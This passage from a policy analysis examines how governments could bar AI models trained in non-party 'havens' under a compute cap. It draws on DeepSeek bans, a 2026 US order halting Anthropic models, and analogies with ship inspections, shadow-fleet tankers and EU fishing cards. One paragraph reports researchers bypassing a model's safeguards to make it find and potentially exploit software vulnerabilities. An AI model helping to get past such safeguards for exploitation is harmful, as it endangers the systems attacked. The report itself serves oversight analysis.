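The easiest case is an American cloud service that runs DeepSeek's original weights. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure cloud since January 2025, and an agency program that sends questions to such a copy clearly uses a DeepSeek implementation. But of the department's reasons, only the concern about flaws in the model itself still applies, because a copy on a server in Virginia doesn't by itself send anything to China or require an account with DeepSeek.

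A fine-tuned copy is almost as clear a case, since it still contains DeepSeek's weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 further trained to answer questions on which the original repeated Chinese government positions. An agency using R1 1776 would probably have to remove it, even though an American company had changed the behaviour that most worried many American critics.

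It is less clear whether a ban covers student models, which are trained on DeepSeek's answers, because the agency receives none of DeepSeek's weights. DHS could argue that the ban applies because the vendor needed a working copy of DeepSeek to get those answers. The vendor could reply that its product contains no implementation of anything by DeepSeek. Even if DHS won the argument, lineage tests would often fail to show that the vendor had distilled DeepSeek.

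Read literally, the phrase also covers ordinary software written with DeepSeek's help. If an engineer used DeepSeek to draft one function in a payroll program, the program was partly "developed using" DeepSeek, even though it contains no AI. The department probably did not intend this, and few agencies could check for it. "Implementations" might also include the free programming libraries that DeepSeek publishes for running models efficiently. Popular open-source tools have adopted some of these libraries, so an agency could be running an American model with DeepSeek's code.

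An agreement could avoid most of these disputes by listing which connections to a haven's model it prohibits and which it permits. Vendors would then know what to ask their suppliers.

### What contractors have to check

The government enforces such orders mainly through its contracts. Mayer Brown explains that federal contractors must regularly check a government website for new orders. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), the first order under the 2018 act, against the Swiss software company Acronis, took effect on 11 July 2025, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not publish it on the site until 18 September. Contractors who checked the site before then would not have found the order.

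The Acronis order covered only intelligence contracts and certain classified systems, yet its meaning was still unclear. An analysis in the National Law Review said contractors were left to speculate about what counted as prohibited "use". It advised them to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they used or sold Acronis products. The standard federal contract clause defines such an inquiry as a search of information the contractor already has, and does not require an audit. A contractor could therefore meet its duty and still supply a tool containing DeepSeek if the tool's maker had not disclosed it.

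Contractors can normally keep using an excluded product outside their federal work. Mayer Brown makes this point about Anthropic, after the administration said that contractors would have to end all commercial activity with the company. The case also shows that the government can use supply-chain law against American developers. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, a federal appeals court relied on a broad reading of the 2018 act when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. A government enforcing a compute cap could presumably use a similar law against developers of any nationality that trained in a haven.

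Public purchasing can also affect private buyers. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the DeepSeek order to influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. A vendor with both public and private customers may find it cheaper to drop DeepSeek altogether than to maintain two versions of its product, though a company with no government business doesn't have this incentive.

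### State rules, bills in Congress and the blacklist

Most other American restrictions also apply only to public bodies. In February 2025, Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek on devices and networks that the state owns or leases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Inside Global Tech reports that the order also covers contractors using state equipment and anyone connected to the state's wireless networks. An employee could still open the app on a personal phone with a private connection.

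A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, is narrower than the DHS order in one important way. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor developed or provided by DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High Flyer, or by a company High Flyer owns. R1 1776 would probably fall outside that definition, because Perplexity developed and provides it. The No Adversarial AI Act, also introduced in 2025, would instead have the federal supply-chain council keep a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for agencies to avoid.

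Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much wider ban in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would forbid anyone from importing AI technology developed or produced in China. This is closer to a test of a model's origin than any restriction in force, but it leaves unclear whether the ban would cover a model that a Chinese company designed in Hangzhou and trained in Malaysia.

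The US government can already ban some foreign software without a new law. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. It did not punish people who kept the software. Kaspersky soon began closing its American business. The ban worked largely because antivirus software is of little use without updates. A copy of a language model, by contrast, keeps working for years without its developer, although newer models gradually make it less attractive.

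Adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List would not by itself stop Americans from using models the company has already published, either. The list restricts what American companies can sell to a listed firm, so it might slow DeepSeek's next training run. An interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of June 2026, the administration had not listed them, because it feared worsening relations with China. Parties to a compute agreement might similarly hesitate to act against a haven that was also a major trading partner.

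### App stores in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Data protection regulators were the first to restrict DeepSeek's consumer app. In Italy, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores on 29 January 2025, a day after the regulator asked DeepSeek what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. On 30 January the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. People who had already installed the app could generally keep using it, and the website remained reachable.

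DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, although existing users and visitors to its website still had access. The commission found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The suspension gave the regulator leverage because DeepSeek wanted the app back in the stores and could fix the problem, whereas a developer that had trained a model above a compute cap could not undo the training.

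In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. DeepSeek had ignored a request to withdraw the app or comply with European rules on sending data abroad. The commissioner could start this process, which affected the whole of Germany, without DeepSeek's consent. The act required Apple and Google to review the report, but let them decide whether to remove the app.

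Apps are easy to block because two companies control most phone app downloads outside China. Removing an app mostly affects people who have not installed it yet. It does not stop a clinic's software from using the same model through an API, and none of the three regulators tried to stop anyone from downloading the weights.

Italy had tried a stronger measure in 2023, when its regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose. The programmers may also have recovered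 by changing how they worked, so the study does not show how many of them returned to ChatGPT. It suggests that blocking a service in one country can disrupt users there within hours but lose much of its effect within a week.

### China's approval system

China has the most developed barrier to foreign AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they open to the public. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other bodies block it by technical means. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

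Chinese technical guidance from February 2024 also told providers that used another company's base model to choose one already registered with the authorities. A Chinese start-up that followed the guidance could not rebrand an unregistered American model and offer it to the public. The provider had to know which model its product used and answer for it, so the regulator did not have to work this out from the product's behaviour.

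The approval system clearly affects large companies. Apple offered ChatGPT to iPhone users elsewhere but needed a local partner for its AI features in China, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple had chosen Alibaba. American models are also largely missing from the Chinese market for other reasons. OpenAI does not offer its services there, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from China. The national firewall blocks many foreign websites.

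The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that use a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese factory can run an American open-weight model for its own engineers. Parties to a compute agreement could copy the registration requirement fairly easily, since it resembles the permits they already require for medicines and aircraft, but many would be far less willing to copy the firewall. Without a firewall, the registration requirement would mainly bind companies that could lose business or assets in the country.

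### Cutting off a hosted model

A government can act much faster when one company controls every copy of a model. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that evening, the company disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not comply while keeping the models available to Americans.

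AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations that the government had approved.

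The US order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models restricted a domestic company's exports rather than banning a foreign model, but it shows how a cloud host can cut off access. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to withdraw the models for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. If AWS were hosting a model trained outside the agreement in a country that had joined it, that country's government could directly order AWS to withdraw the model. AWS could do so without the developer's consent because the weights would already be on its machines.

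The suspension may not have been complete. WireByte's *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) reported a week later that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, still had preview access to Mythos. The halt frustrated other customers and cut short early experiments in using the models for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A compute agreement could reduce such disruption by giving hosts a fixed period to move customers to a permitted model, unless the banned one posed an urgent danger.

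A ban on haven-trained models would also avoid the hardest part of the American order, which is establishing users' citizenship. Companies rarely know it, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to find out. Under a ban, a host would need to know which model it was running and which country the customer was in. Cloud companies already organise their services by region, so the customer's country would usually be easy to determine.

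Banned models are harder for a hosting company to identify when customers upload their own weights. Checking the hash of each uploaded file against a list of banned models would catch exact copies but not fine-tuned versions. To detect those, the host would have to compare the weights directly with those of banned models, and customers with valuable models might strongly object to giving it that access. Parties to the agreement could limit the intrusion by requiring the comparison only for large models offered to the public.

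If the haven's developer serves the model from its own machines, the parties have no domestic host they can order to stop serving it. They could order payment companies, app stores and internet providers to restrict the service, which could make it inconvenient for most customers and unprofitable for the developer, but customers could still reach it.

### Repositories and private copies

Governments have fewer options once a model's weights are published. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that developers had already posted more than 500 models derived from R1 on the site, and that people had downloaded them 2.5 million times. An order to delete R1 would have left these derivatives in place. A regulator would have had to ask Hugging Face to find them too,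 and many of their authors had labelled them accurately only because they had no reason to hide their origin.

Removing a model from well-known repositories would still have some effect, because many companies rely on them for documentation, updates and some assurance that nobody has tampered with the files. A bank might give up a model it could get only from an anonymous source, even if a hobbyist would not. Repositories could also refuse new versions, and a developer in a haven would then lose its easiest way to get improvements to users.

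The last possibility is to forbid people from keeping or running a copy of the model. A large company would probably comply, because its lawyers would insist and its employees might report a violation. But officials could not find most private copies without searching computers, which would be a very intrusive way to enforce a rule about how someone else trained a model.

| Where a government applies the ban | What has happened so far | What stays available |
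|---|---|---|
| Remote service | Anthropic disabled two models within a day | Any published weights |
| Cloud host | AWS withdrew the same models at Anthropic's request | Copies that customers load themselves, and hosts abroad |
| App store | DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea | Installed apps and the website |
| Government purchase | DHS ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek | The whole private market |
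| Model repository | The DeepSeek restrictions left repositories alone | Derivatives and earlier downloads |
| Private download | The DeepSeek restrictions left private copies alone | Nearly every copy |

The most effective orders go to a few large companies that can identify the model and would suffer if they disobeyed. A developer in a haven would need at least one such company to reach paying business customers in party states. Similarly, the European Commission can have a model withdrawn only if the developer or a business that distributes the model is within its reach.

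### Products that do not name their base model

Even a willing company can enforce a ban only on models it knows about. When Cursor announced Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user soon noticed Kimi's name in an identifier the service returned. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its founders said leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. Cursor had not broken any ban, and Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement.

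Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base model. If Kimi had come from a haven, Composer 2 would have been at or near a 25% limit on haven content, and officials would have needed both companies' training records to decide the case. They would have had no case if Cursor had changed the identifier, because the discovery depended on that leftover name and not on a test of the weights, which Cursor had not published.

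Other companies disclose a little more. When the American company Cognition released its coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025, it said it had built on an open-source model but did not say which one. Outsiders concluded that the base was probably GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Cognition's disclosure would have given a customer that wanted to avoid Chinese models a reason to ask which model it had used, a prompt that Cursor's customers did not have.

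Agencies now face this problem with the DeepSeek order. Third-party products are a major tracking challenge, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agency can search its computers for DeepSeek's app and block the company's web addresses, but it cannot search a vendor's servers. The vendor may itself be buying answers from another company that chooses among several models.

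Parties could require every company that sells an AI product to name its base model, and require its suppliers to do the same. A false statement would itself be an offence, which prosecutors could prove from emails, invoices and download records without identifying the model from its answers. Most vendors would probably tell the truth, since one unhappy engineer could expose a lie. The rule would work less well against small sellers abroad, who could close one business and open another before an investigation finished.

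## Whether losing the market would change what havens do

Even if every company in the forty party states obeyed a ban, data centres in the haven could keep training models above the cap. The ban would support the cap only if losing those customers led developers or the government in the haven to act differently. Developers might keep their next models under the cap, or leave. The government might join the agreement. Or both might carry on as before, selling to other countries or relying on other funding.

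It also matters whether a developer that leaves a haven moves to a party state, where the cap would apply, or to another haven, where it would not. Nobody can observe these choices in AI yet, but owners in shipping and fishing have been choosing for decades between following a rule, changing flag and giving up a market. Researchers can rarely be sure why those owners chose as they did.

### Whether inspected ships improve

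Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. Across 874 repeat inspections, officers reported 63% fewer defects at the next inspection. Inspection probably didn't cause all of this improvement. Ports single out ships that look bad, and a ship inspected when its condition is unusually poor will usually look better next time whatever the owner does. The comparison also leaves out ships that owners scrapped or sent to other seas.

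A larger study is less encouraging. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) examined 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2009. Among ships with defects, over 60% had fewer than at their previous inspection, but about 30% had more. The same defects tended to recur. A ship with a fire-safety defect at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, after allowing for its age and type. Certificate defects persisted much less, which Mejia and colleagues suggest is because paperwork is easier to fix. Developers in a haven might likewise improve their training records long before they gave up large training runs.

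There is thinner evidence that inspections prevent accidents, which is their purpose. Mejia and colleagues believe that port inspections played a major part in the fall in accidents, but they explain that this is hard to measure because accident data are poor and nobody can count the accidents that earlier repairs prevented. Researchers have detected an effect on very serious casualties but not on lesser ones. TradeWinds reports that over 70% of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had an inspection that year, but this would be unremarkable if ports had missed a similar share of all ships.

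### Whether flags improve or owners leave them

The recent European figures are not encouraging. According to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), officers carried out 16,474 inspections, detained 688 ships and banned 19 from the region's ports. The detention rate was 4.18%, well above the 2.99% of 2019, and the organisation could not trace the rise to any particular kind of defect. A higher rate can mean worse ships or better-aimed inspections. The rate was about 5.5% in 2007, but in 2011 the ports changed how they choose ships to inspect, so the older figures are not comparable with these.

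The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, using three years of detentions.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
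| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama and Liberia, the best-known flags of convenience, are on the white list. The ten black-listed flags accounted for only about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions. So a country can earn money by registering foreign-owned ships and still keep most of its fleet in reasonable order, perhaps because the owners need access to European ports. Malta and Cyprus were black-listed around 2000 and are now on the white list. But both had to tighten their registers to join the European Union in 2004, so it is hard to credit port inspections alone for the improvement.

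Some owners respond by changing flag instead. Cariou and Wolff, in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships over six years. Ships in worse condition were more likely to switch flag and classification society, as were ships that had switched before. This fits the suspicion that owners switch to avoid inspection, since ports use flag and classification society to choose which ships to inspect. It doesn't prove that motive, because an old ship in poor repair is also more likely to be sold, and a new owner often changes the flag.

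A flag can therefore improve its record just by losing its worst ships to another flag. Similarly, if a haven's most reckless developers left for a neighbouring non-party, the haven would look like a success for the agreement, but the world's total of over-cap training would stay the same.

### Tankers that do without the ports

The operators of all these ships wanted to use the ports that carried out the inspections. Operators of tankers that carry sanctioned oil, mostly from Russia and Iran, often don't. Their tankers load in one country that hasn't joined the sanctions and unload in another. The Paris MoU complains that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them outside its inspection system.

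Western governments have put hundreds of these tankers on sanctions lists, and the owners have responded by changing flag faster. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* found that 36% of the ships sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flag by the time of its count. The average wait before the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45. A separate Lloyd's List count, in *Flag hopping accelerates as shadow fleet matures under sanctions pressure*, found that over 70% of the ships newly sanctioned in one year had changed flag, some of them six times.

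*From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* explains that several major flags of convenience removed tankers carrying sanctioned oil, or refused to register them, when sanctioning states asked. These registries had large legitimate fleets to protect. The tankers moved to obscure flags, whose registers suddenly grew, or sailed under fraudulent ones. A false flag is a risk for owners because it leaves the ship legally stateless, so any country may enforce its own laws against it, but the oil still found buyers.

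The campaign of exclusion led registries that depended on the sanctioning countries' goodwill to cooperate, but shipowners with customers elsewhere carried on. A haven's developers could also carry on if enough rich countries stayed outside the compute agreement. They would have one advantage over the tanker owners, because they could sell through an API without shipping anything through another country's coastal waters.

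### Import bans on fish

Fishing is a closer match for a compute cap than ship safety is, because the harm comes from how much everyone takes in total. Regional organisations set catch limits for species such as tuna and toothfish, but boats registered in non-member countries could ignore the limits and sell the fish to members.

DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, found that fisheries organisations had little success persuading flag-of-convenience states to join their agreements. The organisations then allowed or required their members to refuse fish without documents showing that the boat had followed the rules. This worked much better. Some flag states joined the agreements, and others took steps to stop their ships from fishing. Boats that kept breaking the rules might also struggle to find buyers. This is the best evidence that losing a market can bring outsiders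 into an agreement. It comes from a set of cases rather than an experiment, so it can't show how many countries would have joined anyway, but the earlier failure of persuasion makes trade pressure a plausible cause.

Tyler, in *Saving Fisheries on the High Seas*, is more sceptical about the documents. Nobody reliably checked them, and boats could report false catches. Over 90% of the toothfish traded with catch documents came from members of the Antarctic fisheries commission, but this is weak evidence that the scheme shut outsiders out, because the figure relies on those documents and omits fish sold without them. Tyler wanted the organisations to punish whole countries instead of single boats, because a government would respond sooner to losses across its economy than to the seizure of one boat's catch.

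The European Union has tried something close to that. Since 2010 it has been able to give a country a "yellow card", a formal warning that the country is doing too little against illegal fishing, and then a "red card", which leads to a ban on fish caught by that country's vessels. The EU is the world's largest seafood market, so the threat is serious for a country that exports there. After Thailand got a yellow card in 2015, it rewrote its fisheries law and tightened its monitoring of boats, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019. The EU lifted Panama's first warning in 2014 but issued another five years later.

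In *Flags for sale*, Petrossian, Sosnowski and colleagues (2020) counted the foreign-owned fishing vessels under each flag in 2013 and 2018, and tested 38 possible reasons why owners prefer some flags. Eight were statistically significant in 2013 and ten in 2018. Because they accepted results at the 10% level, about four would be expected by chance each year.

One of the firmest results is that countries with bad EU cards had more foreign-owned vessels than others in both years. The most likely explanation is that the EU warns countries because they attract such fleets. Comparing countries at a single point in time can't separate that from the effect of the card itself, so the changes over time are more useful.

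| Flag | Foreign-owned fishing vessels, 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 178 | 6 |
| Cambodia | 61 | 0 |
| Belize | 55 | 45 |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | 45 | 59 |
| All flags | 1,369 | 1,222 |

The EU banned Cambodian-caught fish in March 2014, and by 2018 every foreign-owned vessel in the data had left the Cambodian flag. The ban was still in force in August 2019 because the Cambodian government had not satisfied the EU. The EU also banned fish from Belize in March 2014, but Belize improved its controls, had the ban lifted within nine months and kept most of its foreign fleet. The EU never banned Honduran fish. Petrossian and colleagues suggest that Honduras may have cleared vessels from its register to avoid a warning, but they did not test this.

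Honduras and Cambodia together lost 233 foreign-owned vessels while the world total fell by only 147, so other flags gained a net 86. The counts don't track individual boats, so some of the 233 may have been scrapped and some of the gains may be new vessels. Still, foreign-owned boats were spread over more flags in 2018 than in 2013, as one would expect if owners were moving away from countries under scrutiny.

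Some boats moved the other way, into the EU's own fleet. In 2016 the EU IUU Fishing Coalition, a group of campaign organisations, identified 23 vessels that had joined or rejoined that fleet after flying the flags of carded countries. This could be a success, since the boats came under stricter rules. The campaigners worried that some of the boats got permission to fish under EU agreements almost at once, despite their history. Environmental Justice Foundation's *Off the Hook* (2020) argues that changing flag helps owners escape penalties for past offences, and recommends that countries refuse any vessel with unpaid fines.

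A compute agreement would face a similar problem with developers that moved in from a haven, because they would bring models they had already trained. If the parties let them sell those models, a company could do one enormous training run in the haven, then move to a party state and apply for a licence. To prevent this, the parties would have to accept the company but refuse to license the model.

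### What a developer in a haven would lose

A fishing company can't stay in business without selling its fish, but AI developers differ much more in how much they depend on foreign customers. The prospectuses that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 show this difference. Neither is a haven developer, but a haven's companies could resemble either.

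MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, more than 70% of it from outside mainland China. Most came from consumer apps, including a companion chatbot and a video generator. App stores and payment companies could quickly cut off much of this app revenue. Zhipu earned most of its money in China. About 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own systems, which foreign app stores can't block. Foreign use of Chinese models has grown greatly since then, so Zhipu is probably more exposed now than its prospectus suggests.

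But even MiniMax's revenue did not cover its costs. It spent about $180 million on research and development in those nine months, more than four times what it earned abroad. Zhipu's research spending in the first half of 2025 was about eight times its total revenue. Investors covered the difference. Losing foreign customers would therefore hurt such companies mainly by changing what investors expect. An investor who bought MiniMax shares expecting worldwide sales would value the company much less if forty countries closed their markets, and the company might find it much harder to raise more money.

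A ban would also put much more pressure on developers attempting the very largest training runs than on those just over the limit. The run in the original example, at ten times the cap, takes 10,000 H100s twelve days and would cost about $5.8 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. MiniMax was earning that much abroad roughly every six weeks. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot to the bill, but a developer could still pay for such a run without any customers in party states. A run a hundred times larger would cost about $580 million at the same price, and few companies could raise that with the richest markets closed to them.

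### Developers that do not need customers

A government can pay for training because it wants prestige, military advantage or independence from foreign suppliers. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, released Falcon 180B for anyone to download. By the usual formula, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the draft treaty's cap. The institute was giving the model away, so a ban on selling it would have had little effect.

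Private backers can be just as patient. DeepSeek's parent, the investment fund High Flyer, paid for the company's early research from trading profits. A fund like that could also keep a model to itself and use it to trade, so it would never apply for a licence in a party state and the parties would have no product to ban.

The same goes for a developer that uses its model mainly to design the next one, the case Scher and colleagues fear most. If the model saves a haven's laboratory a year of engineering, the laboratory gets that full benefit once training ends, even if no foreigner ever pays to use the model. If it later sells a medicine or a chip that the model helped design, only the broader import standard proposed by Trager and colleagues would cover the sale.

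Market pressure also takes time to work. Thailand needed almost four years to satisfy the EU, and fish stocks can recover over such a period if enough fish survive. A laboratory could complete many training runs in that time. If one of them produced a system that nobody could control, pressure that later brought the haven into the agreement would come too late.

### Havens that live on foreign customers

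The most exposed haven would be a small country with no AI companies of its own that hosts data centres for foreign developers, much as Liberia registers foreign ships. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100s in constant use would bring in about $175 million a year. That would be a large sum for a country like Antigua and Barbuda, whose economy produces around $2 billion a year, although much of it would go to the chips' foreign owners. The local government would get taxes and fees, and residents would get some jobs.

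Such a country has little reason to defend over-cap training for its own sake. If the parties barred every model trained there from their markets, developers who wanted to sell in party states would rent computing power elsewhere, and the government might soon decide that joining the agreement would be more profitable. As a member, it could still rent out its data centres for training below the cap or for running permitted models.

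Moving a training run is also harder than changing a ship's flag, which takes only new papers. The developer needs another building with thousands of connected chips and enough electricity. If the parties controlled sales of new chips, there might be few such buildings to move to. But the parties would have to apply the ban to every non-party from the start. If they instead warned countries one at a time after investigating them, as the EU does, a developer could use the delay to book space in the next haven.

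Not every tenant would leave. Those that sell to hospitals and software firms in party states would leave first, because they would have the most to lose. A state-backed laboratory or a trading fund could stay, and might get the departing tenants' machines at a discount.
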